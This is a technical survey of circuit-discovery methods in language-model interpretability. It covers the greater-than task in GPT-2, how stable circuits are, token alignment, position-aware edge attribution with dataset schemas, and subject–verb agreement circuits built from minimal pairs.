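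Zero ablation is also a crude way to include the decision to output a name. A component can look necessary just because later components rely on its constant offset and the model breaks down without it. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads that emerge when models are trained to reason, uses zero ablation after mean ablation had often shown little difference between groups of heads. Because of this problem, it treats a large drop only as evidence that the model needs the heads' complete output, not as a measurement of the mechanism. For the indirect-object task, a corrupted prompt that calls for a word other than a name would test the decision more directly, using activations that the model produces on ordinary text.

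## What the year template of the greater-than task fixes in advance

The greater-than task also takes a decision for granted, here that the next token is a number. GPT-2 small reads a sentence such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" and should continue with a two-digit number above 32. Hanna, Liu and Variengien (2023) built the task from a single sentence frame in *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?*, so their data can't show how the model decides that a year comes next, or that it should be a later year.

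### One frame and the years that fit it

Every prompt follows the pattern "The [noun] lasted from the year XXYY to the year XX". The noun is one of 120 words for things that can last, such as "dynasty" or "siege". The century digits, XX, run from 11 to 17, and the last two digits of the start year, YY, run from 02 to 98.

The tokenizer, which splits text into tokens, limits which years the template can use. It keeps frequent strings whole, so multiples of 100 and years in the 20th century are single tokens, while 1732 becomes "17" and "32". In ordinary text, "1700" never appears as "17" followed by "00", so the model doesn't learn to predict "00" after "17". Hanna and colleagues excluded all single-token years. They also excluded each century's lowest and highest remaining year as start years, so that every prompt has at least one right and one wrong answer that the model could naturally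 produce. The data therefore contain no 20th-century years, although these are among the most frequent in text.

The metric is the probability difference:

$$\sum_{y > YY} p_y - \sum_{y \le YY} p_y,$$

where $p_y$ is the probability of the two-digit year $y$. It ranges from −1 to 1, and GPT-2 small averages 81.7% on 10,000 prompts. A model that always answered "99" could also score well, so Hanna and colleagues added a second measure, $p_{YY+1} - p_{YY-1}$, which shows how sharply the probability rises at the start year. It averages 6.0%.

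The probability difference gives all later years equal weight. GPT-2 small assigns more probability to the first 15 to 20 years after the start year, possibly because wars and dynasties in its training data typically last about that long. A component that only shifts probability among the later years does not change the score.

### What the 01 prompt leaves unchanged

To corrupt a prompt, Hanna and colleagues replaced the last two digits of the start year with 01. "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" becomes "The war lasted from the year 1701 to the year 17", which changes the valid answers from 33 to 99 to 02 to 99. The noun and the century stay the same, and both prompts require two digits that make the end year later than the start year. Patching therefore misses any component that handles only these shared features.

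GPT-2 small can handle at least one of these features, the century, by itself. When Hanna and colleagues removed the final "17" from the prompts, 94% of the probability on the model's top 100 tokens went to valid continuations, either a suitable century or a complete later year. Because the template supplies the century, the published circuit doesn't cover how the model chooses it. The circuit would also omit any component that adjusts the predicted duration to the type of event, such as a shorter one for a siege than for a dynasty.

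The corruption is also much stronger for some start years than for others. Suppose a model spreads its probability evenly over all valid years up to 99, so it scores 1 on every clean prompt. On the 01 prompt, it spreads its probability over 02 to 99, which gives a score of $(100 - 2\,YY)/98$ against an original start year ending in $YY$. This is 0.82 for a start year ending in 10 and −0.82 for one ending in 90. The corruption lowers the score by 0.18 in the first case and 1.82 in the second, so late start years have the most influence on the average.

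The number 01 is also unusual because the heads that read the start year attend less to years ending in 01 than to most others. Patching from the 01 prompt therefore changes both which year these heads read and how strongly they read it. A corrupted prompt with a more typical year, such as 1755, would change the attention less. However, it would no longer lower the score on prompts whose start year ends in a number below 55, because every year above 55 is also a valid answer to those prompts.

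### The circuit and its tests

Hanna and colleagues worked backwards from the logits with path patching, as Wang and colleagues had done for indirect object identification. They found that MLP layers 8 to 11 and head 9.1 had the largest direct effects on the answer. They then looked for components that act through those MLPs and added heads 5.1, 5.5, 6.9, 7.10, 8.8 and 8.11 to the circuit.

At the end of the prompt, the heads attend to the last two digits of the start year and copy them into the residual stream. MLPs 9 and 10 then raise the logits for years after it. MLP 11 raises the logits for roughly the next 50 years, and MLP 8 acts mainly through the later MLPs. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024), which breaks MLP layers into more interpretable features, started from a single prompt and also traced the answer to MLP 10 and head 9.1.

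To test the circuit, Hanna and colleagues gave it the clean prompt and the rest of the model the 01 prompt. The probability difference was 72.7%, which they report as 89.5% of the original performance. When they gave the circuit the 01 prompt and the rest of the model the clean one, the probability difference fell to −36.6%. The negative value makes sense if GPT-2 small favours years shortly after the start year, because the circuit then favours years shortly after 01, most of which are too early.

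The first test shows that the circuit can carry the information about YY, and the second shows that the rest of the model can't replace it. Neither test removes information about the noun, the century or the form of the answer, because the 01 prompt supplies all of it to the rest of the model. The score also does little to distinguish these heads from other selections. *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers using Contextual Decomposition* (2024) selected heads automatically and got a probability difference of 0.761, against 0.768 for the heads of Hanna and colleagues when more of the MLPs stayed intact.

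### Where the circuit works and where it misfires

Hanna and colleagues also tried prompts from outside the template. The last column of the table shows how much of the model's performance remained when they ablated everything except the original circuit.

| Prompt | Correct answer | GPT-2 small's answer | Recovered by the circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The [noun] started in the year 17YY and ended in the year 17 | Above YY | Above YY | 98.8% |
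| The price of that [luxury good] ranges from \$ 17YY to \$ 17 | Above YY | Above YY | 88.9% |
| 1599, 1607, 1633, 1679, 17YY, 17 | Above YY | Above YY | 67.8% |
| The [noun] ended in the year 17YY and started in the year 17 | Below YY | Above YY | Over 90% |
| The [noun] lasted from the year 7YY BC to the year 7 | Below YY | Above YY | Over 90% |
| 17YY is smaller than 17 | Above YY | YY | Model uses other components |

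For the number sequence, adding MLP 7 and two more heads raised the recovery to 90.3%. The circuit therefore isn't specific to the word "lasted" or to dates, but exactly which components it includes depends on the prompt.

The correct answer to the fourth and fifth prompts is a smaller number, yet the same circuit produced a larger one. The circuit was also active on random sequences of years, where a larger number is no more correct than a smaller one. GPT-2 small mostly continued short sequences with a number above the last one, and this preference disappeared only when the sequence had about 20 numbers. The correct completion of "17YY is smaller than 17" is a larger number, but the model repeated YY and relied on a different set of heads and MLPs.

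The name "greater-than circuit" accurately describes the output, a number above YY, but it is misleading if it implies that the circuit detects whether the sentence calls for a larger number. A larger number is always correct in the original template, so a circuit that raises the probability of larger numbers whenever a text looks like a range or a series would behave the same way there. The 01 corruption can't distinguish these possibilities either, because its correct answer is also a larger number.

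The "smaller than" prompt shows that something in GPT-2 small must still determine when the circuit becomes active. Finding it would require comparing a prompt that activates the circuit with one that doesn't. Hanna and colleagues leave open whether the circuit computes a comparison or looks up memorised lists of later years, and place it somewhere between the two. They warn other researchers that the dataset effectively sets the scope of the phenomenon being studied.

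### How much the edges depend on the sample

The tests outside the template show what one circuit does on new prompts. Méloux and colleagues instead searched for a new circuit each time they changed the data. They used EAP-IG on the greater-than, indirect-object and subject–verb agreement tasks, with GPT-2 small, Llama-3.2-1B and its instruction-tuned version.

They changed the data in three ways: they drew 100 bootstrap resamples at random from the original dataset, with repeats allowed, generated new datasets of the same kind, and paraphrased the prompts for every task except agreement. They measured edge overlap, the number of edges in both circuits divided by the number in either, and circuit error, the share of prompts on which a circuit's answer differs from the full model's. The last two columns of the table are recalculated without the agreement task so that all three rows cover the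 same tasks.

| Change to the data | Edge overlap | Circuit error | Overlap without agreement | Error without agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap resampling | 0.561 | 0.440 | 0.43 | 0.38 |
| New datasets | 0.790 | 0.300 | 0.75 | 0.16 |
| Paraphrases | 0.799 | 0.150 | 0.80 | 0.15 |

In the original averages, paraphrasing seems to halve the error compared with new datasets. Almost all of this difference disappears without the agreement task, on which the Llama circuits had errors of about 0.75.

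The low overlap under bootstrap resampling is harder to interpret. A bootstrap imitates drawing new data, so it should produce about as much variation as new datasets of the same size. On the indirect-object task in Llama-3.2-1B, the error was 0.66 with bootstrap resampling and 0.15 with new datasets. Sampling alone can't explain a gap that large, so the two experiments probably also differed in the source or size of their data.

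In small circuits, a few differing edges lower the overlap a lot. If two circuits of 16 edges share 12, they have 20 distinct edges in total, and their overlap is 0.6. The agreement circuit in GPT-2 small had only one edge, and its overlap was 1. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest requiring an average overlap above 0.8 over at least 100 resamples before calling a circuit stable. The one-edge circuit passes, although it is little help in understanding how the model makes verbs agree.

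Part of the variation comes from the model itself. When Méloux and colleagues measured exact effects in GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of an edge's effect across prompts was typically about half the mean. Averaging over 100 prompts would reduce the standard error to about 5% of the mean, but many edges have similar scores, so even errors that small can change which edges pass the cutoff. The EAP estimates were noisier, often with a standard deviation larger than the mean.

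A better estimate can reduce this problem. EAP-IG multiplies an activation's total change by an average gradient. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) instead divide the change into small steps and multiply each step by the gradient at that point. In tests on four GPT-2 and Pythia models, including tests on the greater-than task, their circuits overlapped across samples at least as much as those from EAP-IG. But their greater-than data still use only the original sentence frame and the 01 corruption.

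### Changing the counterfactual

More data reduces sampling variance, but two corruption schemes could give different circuits even with unlimited data, because they define different average effects. Bootstrap resamples of the greater-than data all share the same template and the same 01 corruption, so a circuit could be identical in every resample and still leave out whatever the model uses to choose the century.

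Méloux and colleagues tested this sensitivity in GPT-2 small by adding noise to the token embeddings, at strengths from 0.01 to 5. The selected edges changed with the noise strength, and the overlap between circuits varied most, relative to its mean, at a strength of about 0.2. Zhang and Nanda had already shown that noise and the 01 prompt can pick out different heads on the greater-than task.

They also replaced activations with means instead of activations from the corrupted prompt. For greater-than in the instruction-trained Llama model, the corrupted prompts gave a circuit of 16 edges and the means gave one of 28. The overlap was 0.571, which is 16 divided by 28, so the larger circuit must contain every edge of the smaller one. The two circuits had almost the same error, 0.20 and 0.19.

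One method finds all the edges that the other finds and adds 12, so their overlap of 0.571 doesn't necessarily mean that they disagree about the mechanism. Some of the extra edges may carry information about the noun or the century, because a mean over many prompts removes that information and the 01 prompt keeps it. The extra edges could also reflect a different scale of scores, and the published figures don't show which explanation is right. With a separate mean for each token position, the circuit had 33 edges and its error rose to 0.41, so the type of mean matters too.

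### Different edges, similar behaviour

On the greater-than task, the overlap in the two Llama models changed much more than the error did.

| Change to the data | Llama-3.2-1B: overlap | Error | Instruction-trained: overlap | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap resampling | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| New datasets | 0.74 | 0.24 | 0.51 | 0.18 |
| Paraphrases | 0.64 | 0.22 | 0.85 | 0.17 |

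This can happen when several edges carry the same information, so that a circuit needs only some of them. It can also happen when the edges near the cutoff have little effect, because edge overlap counts a negligible edge as much as an essential one.

In GPT-2 small, Méloux and colleagues varied the data, the scoring method and the ablation together and collected 330 greater-than circuits. Only 464 of the model's 32,491 edges appeared in any of them. The edge from MLP 10 to the logits appeared in 91.5% of the circuits, the edge from MLP 9 to MLP 10 in 89.1%, and the edge from head 9.1 to the logits in 51.8%. The most stable edges involve the MLPs that Hanna and colleagues identified as computing the answer, while their selection of heads is less well supported.

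But similar error rates don't prove that circuits behave alike. Two circuits can each fail on 20% of prompts, but on different ones. The error rate of an empty circuit would also be a useful baseline. If it were close to 20% too, the similar error rates would only show that none of the circuits did much better than an empty one.

Studies of other tasks differ on whether circuits with different edges behave alike. Bayat Makou and colleagues found circuits with different edges that were interchangeable on a copying task. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, varied seven analytic choices on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small, and the median pair of circuits shared only 4% of its edges. The circuits' behaviour agreed barely more than expected by chance (Cohen's kappa of 0.015). Running all the greater-than circuits on the same prompts and comparing their answers one by one would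 show which case applies to them.

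## Prompts of unequal length and the need to align tokens

Every greater-than prompt has 12 tokens, and each position has the same role in all of them. The last two digits of the start year, for example, are always the eighth token. Most sentences don't line up like this, which is a problem for any method that patches one position at a time.

### What a longer name does to a patch

A transformer computes a separate activation for each component at each token position, so a patch at position 5 inserts the activation from position 5 of the other run. The result is meaningful only if the two tokens have the same role in their sentences.

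Suppose the clean prompt is "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The corrupted prompt replaces "Mary" with "Marlena", which the tokenizer splits into "Mar" and "lena". Every token after the name then moves one position to the right.

| Position | Clean prompt | Corrupted prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Mary | Mar |
| 3 | and | lena |
| 4 | John | and |
| 10 | John | , |
| 14 | to | drink |
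| 15 | – | to |

A researcher patches position 14 of the clean run to learn how the changed name affects the prediction, but the corrupted activation there comes from "drink", after which the model predicts a word like "to". Inserting it would lower the logit of "Mary" for reasons unrelated to the name. At position 10, the activation of a comma would replace that of the second "John", removing the signal that a name is repeated even though both prompts repeat one.

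Counting positions from the end of the prompt lines up everything after the name, but the two tokens "Mar" and "lena" still match only one token in the other prompt. GPT-2 also adds a learned vector for each absolute position, so the shift would slightly change every later activation. Patching only the last token avoids most of these problems, but it can't show where in the sentence the model processes the name.

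### What alignment requires of a dataset

Researchers usually avoid the problem by writing prompts whose tokens line up. Wang and colleagues used only names, places and objects that are single tokens. *Contextualize-then-Aggregate* (2025), a study of how Gemma-2 2B learns tasks from examples in its prompt, allows words of several tokens but keeps the number of tokens in each example's input and output identical. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* uses only corruptions that preserve the token count on all four of its tasks.

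Another way to align tokens is to keep the whole sentence frame fixed. Bayat Makou and colleagues use six-token prompts for subject–verb agreement. Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, use 34-token prompts about whether a goal is short-term or long-term. They chose a version of Qwen3-4B that answers without first writing out its reasoning, partly because generated reasoning would shift the later tokens out of alignment.

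Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *From Reasoning to Answer*, studied models that write out their reasoning. The questions in each pair differed in one word, such as "pentagon" instead of "hexagon", but the models' reasoning differed in length and format. The researchers standardised the closing phrases and padded the reasoning and answers to equal lengths. Most of the reasoning tokens still didn't match, so the team patched only a short phrase inserted into the reasoning and a few tokens near the end of the answer.

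These restrictions exclude several phenomena:

- **Words of several tokens.** Rare names and technical terms often fall into this group. If a model has components that combine the pieces of a word, a dataset of single-token words won't reveal them.
- **Insertions and deletions.** Adding "not" to a sentence usually makes it longer, so negation is hard to study with a minimal change.
- **Changes of word order.** Two paraphrases can have the same number of tokens and still have different roles at the same position.
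- **Reasoning of varying length.** A harder problem may need more steps, and equal-length pairs hide this difference.

Adding noise to the embeddings leaves every token in place and so avoids the mismatch, but it has the drawbacks described earlier.

### Adding up scores over positions

Many automatic methods, including EAP, ignore token position when they build a circuit. They add up an edge's scores over all tokens and include the edge at every position or at none. Researchers can then average scores over prompt pairs of different lengths, although the tokens of the two prompts in each pair must still line up.

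The sum can hide large effects and exaggerate small ones, as these invented scores show.

| Edge | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | −8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 |

Edge A has the largest effect at any single token, but its effects sum to zero across positions, so it ranks last. Edge C ranks first because its small effects add up. Edge A's sum correctly estimates the effect of patching that edge at every position at once. It is misleading only if the researcher concludes from it that the edge does nothing.

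Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025), in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery*, measured both problems on the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small. To measure cancellation, they ranked edges with and without letting positive and negative scores cancel across positions. The two lists of the top 1% of edges differed in 17.1% of their entries, while lists made with the same method on different samples of the data differed in 3.9%. To measure exaggeration, they ranked edges by the sum of their absolute scores across positions and by their largest absolute score at any position. The top 1% differed in 17.5% of entries, against 3.6% between samples. Ignoring position therefore changes about one in six of the highest-ranked edges.

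### Keeping the scores separate

Haklay and colleagues extended EAP by giving every component a separate node at each token position. They call the method position-aware edge attribution patching (PEAP). In their graph, an edge can connect two components at the same token or carry information through an attention head from one token to a later one.

To score a connection from token $t'$ to token $t$, they recompute the head's output at $t$ with one ingredient taken from the corrupted run. If the ingredient is the value at $t'$, this changes the content the head copies. If it is the key at $t'$, this changes how much attention the head pays to that token. They then estimate the effect on the metric $M$ as

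$$g(e) \approx (z^*_{h_t} - z_{h_t})^\top \nabla_{z_{h_t}} M(x),$$

where $z_{h_t}$ is the head's output on the clean prompt $x$ and $z^*_{h_t}$ is the recomputed output.

Giving each edge a position enlarges the graph for indirect-object prompts in GPT-2 small from 32,491 edges to about 590,000 on average. To build a circuit, Haklay and colleagues start from the logits at the last token. They repeatedly add the edge with the largest absolute score among those leading into a node already in the circuit. Finally, they remove any node that has no path from the embeddings.

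On the greater-than task, the position-aware circuits were about as faithful as EAP circuits that had orders of magnitude more edges. Some of this difference comes from how edges are counted, because an edge in an EAP circuit must be included at all 12 positions, even those where it does nothing.

### A schema for sentences of different lengths

The greater-than prompts are already aligned, so Haklay and colleagues could average the scores at each position directly. For prompts of different lengths, they use a dataset schema, which divides every prompt into the same labelled spans in the same order. Each span covers one or more consecutive tokens with the same role.

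The table applies a possible schema to two sentences based on their example, assuming that "Black" and "Plague" are one token each.

| Span | "The war lasted from 1453 to 14" | Positions | "The Black Plague lasted from 1346 to 13" | Positions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Article | The | 1 | The | 1 |
| Subject | war | 2 | Black Plague | 2–3 |
| Verb phrase | lasted from | 3–4 | lasted from | 4–5 |
| Start century | 14 | 5 | 13 | 6 |
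| Start year | 53 | 6 | 46 | 7 |
| Link | to | 7 | to | 8 |
| End century | 14 | 8 | 13 | 9 |

Consider the edge through which one attention head carries values from the subject to the end century. In the first sentence it corresponds to a single edge between tokens, from position 2 to position 8. In the second it corresponds to two edges, from positions 2 and 3 to position 9. The score of the span-level edge is the sum within each sentence, averaged over the $N$ prompts in the dataset:

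$$\bar{g}(e) = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \; \sum_{t \in T_i(e)} g_i(t),$$

where $T_i(e)$ is the set of token-level edges in prompt $i$ that correspond to $e$, and $g_i(t)$ is the score of one such edge $t$. If the scores are 0.4 in the first sentence and 0.1 and 0.5 in the second, the sums are 0.4 and 0.6, and the edge scores 0.5. To test a circuit that contains this edge, Haklay and colleagues convert it back, keeping one token-level edge in the first sentence and both in the second.

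Effects can still cancel inside a span. If the two scores in the second sentence were 0.5 and −0.5, that sentence would contribute nothing. The spans must also appear in the same order in every prompt. Haklay and colleagues therefore split the indirect-object data into prompts that mention the indirect object first and prompts that mention the subject first. A single schema for both would have to put the two names in one span, mixing their effects.

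A schema lines up different pairs with each other, but not the two prompts within a pair. PEAP subtracts activations at the same position, so a corrupted prompt with an extra token would cause the same trouble as "Marlena". Rios-Sialer and colleagues deal with this in one of their datasets, where amounts of money and lengths of time take up different numbers of tokens. They mark the start of each section of the prompt and match the positions in between by proportion. If a section runs from token 40 to token 50 in one prompt and from 43 to 58 in the other, token 44 corresponds to token $43 + \frac{4}{10} \times 15 = 49$. The matched sections play the same role, but the individual tokens matched within them may play different roles.

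Their 34-token prompts did not need this matching, and layer 24 had the largest effect of any attention layer in both datasets, so the matching alone is unlikely to have produced that result. The most important MLP layers differed between the datasets, but this could be because the tasks also differed.

*From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) uses a coarser solution to study how models count letters. Its prompts include "The number of a's in apple is", and one of its corruptions replaces "apple" with "ada". It groups the effects by whether they occur before, at or after the word, which amounts to a schema of three spans.

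### Tasks, models and automatic schemas

Haklay and colleagues tested their method using 500 prompts to find circuits and 500 to evaluate them. Besides the greater-than and indirect-object tasks, they used Winobias, a benchmark for gender bias. In one prompt, a doctor offers apples to a nurse "because she had too many of them", and the model must name the person "she" refers to. The correct answer is "doctor", but Llama-3-8B gave the stereotyped answer on 64.8% of such prompts. The researchers kept only the prompts that got the stereotyped answer, to find the components behind the bias.

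The main measure of faithfulness was the share of prompts on which the circuit and the full model predicted the same token. On every task, circuits built with schemas reached high faithfulness at much smaller sizes than circuits that ignore position.

Writing schemas by hand takes time and knowledge of the task, so Haklay and colleagues also had Anthropic's language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet write them. The model proposed a schema for each of three groups of five prompts, merged the three into one and applied the result to each prompt. A program checked that every token belonged to exactly one span and that the spans were in the right order. If the merged schema failed on too many of the 15 prompts, the process started again.

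In a second version, Claude also received a mask marking the tokens that most influenced the studied model's output. The researchers computed the mask from the gradient of the metric with respect to each token's embedding. They told Claude to give a token its own span if it mattered in many prompts. The table compares these schemas with those designed by people.

| Task | Model | Faithfulness with automatic schema and mask, compared with human schema |
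|---|---|---|
| Greater-than | GPT-2 small | No significant difference |
| Indirect object | GPT-2 small | Very similar |
| Indirect object | Llama-3-8B | Slightly higher in the main run, no clear difference across three runs |
| Winobias | Llama-3-8B | Comparable |

The automatic process wasn't always reliable. In one run, Claude's divisions passed the program's checks on only 48.1% of the indirect-object prompts. Haklay and colleagues ran the process three times and reported the best run, in which at least 92% of the prompts passed on every task. Llama-3-70B and GPT-4o didn't meet the researchers' threshold.

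Small Winobias circuits often gave the correct answer, although the full model gave the biased one on all these prompts. The biased answer became more common as the researchers added edges.

### Whether a schema assumes the answer

Someone has to decide which spans have the same role, and that decision can reintroduce the researcher's hypothesis into the analysis. The human schema for the indirect-object task has separate spans for the two names, the token after the subject, the repeated subject and the last token. Haklay and colleagues took these roles from Wang and colleagues, who had earlier identified them as important to the circuit. A compact circuit found with this schema is therefore not fully independent evidence for the earlier circuit.

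A schema also limits what a circuit can distinguish. Without the mask, Claude put the whole start year of the greater-than prompts in one span, so no circuit could treat "17" and "32" differently. The human schema and the one made with the mask separated the two parts. The coarser schema gave less faithful circuits at small sizes but did better at larger ones.

Ignoring position means assuming that an edge belongs in the circuit at every token or at none. A schema at least makes the assumptions explicit, and researchers can compare several schemas by the faithfulness of their circuits. Using the mask leaves less of the decision to people, but the mask depends on the chosen prompts and metric, and a language model still groups the tokens across sentences.

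Averaging faithfulness across prompts can also hide differences between prompts that share a label. A model might process "war" and "Black Plague" differently because it must combine the two tokens of the longer name. Testing the circuit separately on one-token and two-token subjects would help reveal such a difference.

### Filters in recent studies

Studies from 2026 still restrict their data to make patching possible. In *Revealing Algorithmic Deductive Circuits for Logical Reasoning*, Nguyen, Dang and Inoue (2026) looked for attention heads that choose facts and rules in logic problems. The problems use a single letter for each statement, in facts such as "V is true" and rules such as "If D, J then N". The model writes out its inferences step by step, following worked examples in the prompt. The program that generates the data pairs each prompt with a version in which a fact, a rule or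 the worked examples are corrupted. It keeps a pair only if both prompts have the same structure, and tries up to ten times as many candidates as it needs.

Nguyen and colleagues looked for heads that follow a search strategy by changing the order in which the worked examples derive new facts. In one of their pairs, the original and corrupted chains of reasoning derive the same two facts in opposite orders. They required the corrupted chain to be as long as the original. This excludes examples in which one strategy needs more steps than the other, although the number of steps is an important difference between search strategies.

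The heads found with these prompts also matter on other prompts. Setting about 3% of the heads to zero reduced the accuracy of inference steps on the generated problems to almost zero. It also lowered scores on two established logic benchmarks, ProntoQA and ProofWriter, much more than removing random heads did. But this test can't reveal additional heads that a model might need for longer statements or chains of unequal length.

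*Spontaneous Context Restoration* (Garg and Beck, 2026) examines how models answer correctly when part of the prompt is damaged. Garg and Beck deleted words, replaced them with common words such as "the", scrambled their letters, or inserted irrelevant sentences. Deletion and replacement did the most harm. Because deletions and insertions change the number of tokens, Garg and Beck used patching in the five pretrained models only for replaced and scrambled words.

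Garg and Beck found that restoring clean activations had the largest effect at the damaged words in early layers and at the undamaged words in later ones. Replacing or misspelling a word can also change the token count, so they excluded pairs whose lengths differed. This probably removed a larger share of the heavily damaged prompts, since each altered word is another chance for the lengths to differ.

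For deletions and insertions, Garg and Beck relied on methods that read only the last token, such as training a classifier on its activation to predict whether the model will answer correctly. These methods work on prompts of any length but don't show where in the prompt the model recovers the missing information. Matching positions by proportion could pair a misspelled word with a shorter original, but it wouldn't help with a deleted word, because the damaged prompt has no position where the word's activation could be restored.

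## Minimal pairs and the subject–verb agreement circuit

Linguists wrote minimal pairs long before anyone used closely matched sentences for patching. A minimal pair is two sentences that differ in one grammatical property, such as "The key is here" and the ungrammatical "The keys is here". If people or models respond differently to the two, the cause must be that property or something that changes with it.

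Subject–verb agreement is a popular test because the simple rule of matching the verb to the nearest noun can fail. In "The key to the cabinets is here", the nearest noun, "cabinets", is plural, but the verb must agree with "key". Linguists call a misleading noun like "cabinets" an attractor.

### How BLiMP and SyntaxGym build their sentences

*BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019), the best-known collection of minimal pairs, has 1,000 pairs for each of 67 contrasts in English grammar. Linguists wrote a template for each contrast, and a program filled it from a vocabulary of over 3,000 entries. A model passes a pair if it gives the acceptable sentence a higher probability than the unacceptable one. Twenty people chose the better sentence in each of a sample of pairs, and the majority agreed with the intended answer 96.4% of the time.

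A sentence can also be improbable because it is long or contains rare words. The two sentences in a BLiMP pair therefore have the same length and differ in at most one vocabulary entry. But length is counted in entries, so "visit" and "drop by" each count as one.

Hu, Gauthier and colleagues (2020), in *A Systematic Assessment of Syntactic Generalization in Neural Language Models*, measure the probability of a critical word or phrase instead of the whole sentence. Their 34 test suites are available on an online platform called SyntaxGym. Each suite usually has 20 to 30 items, and each item appears in several versions, called conditions, that divide into the same regions. (Hu and colleagues sort the suites into six "circuits", but they mean kinds of grammatical processing, not parts of a network.)

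Most suites vary two properties. For example, readers of "The child kicked in the chaos found her way back home" are surprised by "found" because they take "kicked" to be the main verb. Replacing "kicked" with "forgotten" should make "found" less surprising, and so should writing "who was kicked". Changing the verb should also matter less when "who was" is present. Testing this last prediction takes more than one pair of sentences, and a model that merely gives "found" a higher probability after "forgotten", with or without "who was", would fail.

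### From an acceptability test to a patching pair

"The cats annoy Tim" and "The cats annoys Tim" work well as an acceptability test but not for patching, because a model that reads from left to right has the same activations on both until it reaches the verb. To find out how the model chooses the verb form, researchers need two grammatical beginnings that require different forms, such as "The cats" and "The cat".

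Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024), in *CausalGym*, converted SyntaxGym suites into such pairs. The table shows what they did with one item.

| Original condition | Grammatical | Result of the conversion |
|---|---|---|
| The author near the senators is good | Yes | "The author near the senators", followed by "is" |
| The author near the senators are good | No | Dropped |
| The authors near the senator is good | No | Dropped |
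| The authors near the senator are good | Yes | "The authors near the senators", followed by "are" |

In the original item, the second noun always has the opposite number from the subject, so both nouns change within a pair. Arora and colleagues kept the second noun the same, so only the subject's number differs. They also mixed words from different items to generate enough pairs. BLiMP has many more examples, but they chose SyntaxGym because its format needed little adaptation to produce pairs of grammatical sentences.

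*Beyond Patching* (2026) adapts BLiMP for circuit discovery, with pairs such as "These students who loved the Borgias" and "This student who loved the Borgias". The determiner has to change with the noun because "this students" is ungrammatical. Both words then indicate number, so restoring activations at the noun alone leaves the determiner's contribution corrupted. Prompts that begin with "the" avoid this problem.

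In some languages, the verb has the same form for every subject, so both prompts have the same correct continuation and there is no second verb form to compare it with. *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026), which compares attention heads across languages, therefore also measures how far patching restores the correct verb's logit alone. This works for any language, but it would also count a component that raises the logits of all verbs.

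### Agreement with and without intervening words

Finlayson, Shieber and colleagues (2021), in *Causal Analysis of Syntactic Agreement Mechanisms in Neural Language Models*, studied six sentence structures with 300 prompts each. They switched the subject between singular and plural and left the other words unchanged. They then ran the model on the original prompt, setting one neuron at a time to the value it had on the changed prompt. They measured a neuron's effect as the relative change in the ratio of the wrong verb form's probability to the right one's.

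| Structure | Example | Layers with the largest effects in GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | The athlete confuses | The last layers |
| Within a relative clause | The friend that the lawyers like | The last layers |
| Across one adverb | The kids gently admire | The first layer and the upper-middle layers |
| Across two adverbs | The father openly and deliberately avoids | The first layer and the upper-middle layers |
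| Across a prepositional phrase | The mother behind the cars approves | The first layer and the upper-middle layers |
| Across a relative clause | The farmer that the parents love confuses | The first layer and the upper-middle layers |

A single adverb between the subject and the verb was enough to produce the second pattern, so the pattern depends on whether anything separates the two. Finlayson and colleagues found the same division in Transformer-XL and conclude that both models have two mechanisms for agreement. A third model, XLNet, had a similar pattern across layers for all the structures.

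Part of this division may come from the transformer architecture. If the subject is the last word, the model predicts the verb at the subject's position, so even a change in the last layer there can affect the prediction. If other words follow the subject, attention first has to move the subject's grammatical number to a later position, so a change at the subject in the last layer can't affect the prediction. A model could therefore process number in the same way in both cases and still show two different patterns across layers.

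Finlayson and colleagues also compared structures by the 5% of neurons with the largest effects in each layer. Structures with similar grammar shared more of these neurons. For GPT-2 Medium, the researchers picked layer 21 of 24 because the overlap there best matched their expectations. XLNet had less overlap between structures than the other models, despite its uniform pattern over layers. Two structures can therefore depend on different neurons in the same layers.

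### Agreement circuits made of learned features

Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, used features from sparse autoencoders instead. A sparse autoencoder is a network trained to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few features, each a direction in activation space that often corresponds to a recognisable concept, such as a plural noun. An error term holds the part of the activation that the features do not reproduce.

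Marks and colleagues adapted four of Finlayson's structures: simple agreement, agreement within a relative clause, agreement across a relative clause, and agreement across a prepositional phrase. The two prompts in each pair differed only in the subject's number. They estimated the effect of every feature and error term at each token position, kept those with effects above a threshold, and replaced the rest with their means. About 100 of these features and error terms explained most of Pythia-70M's performance, and about 500 explained most of Gemma-2-2B's. When they used neurons instead, explaining half of the performance took around 1,500 neurons in Pythia-70M and 50,000 in Gemma-2-2B.

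The comparison favours features, because each error term is a whole vector, which can carry far more information than one neuron. Removing the error terms from the residual stream severely reduced performance. The evaluation also excluded the first third of each circuit, because early layers handle specific words and the test sentences contained different ones. The results therefore provide little evidence about how the models recognise that a particular noun is plural.

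For agreement across a relative clause, Marks and colleagues examined smaller circuits of 86 nodes in Pythia and 223 in Gemma by hand. Some features detect the subject's number and promote matching verbs. In a second pathway, features that detect phrase and clause boundaries help move the subject's number to the end of the clause. These circuits overlapped substantially with those for agreement across a prepositional phrase and less with those for the other two structures. Finlayson and colleagues had found a similar grouping in other models. But both small circuits had a faithfulness of only 0.21, so most of the behaviour lies outside them and may follow a different pattern.

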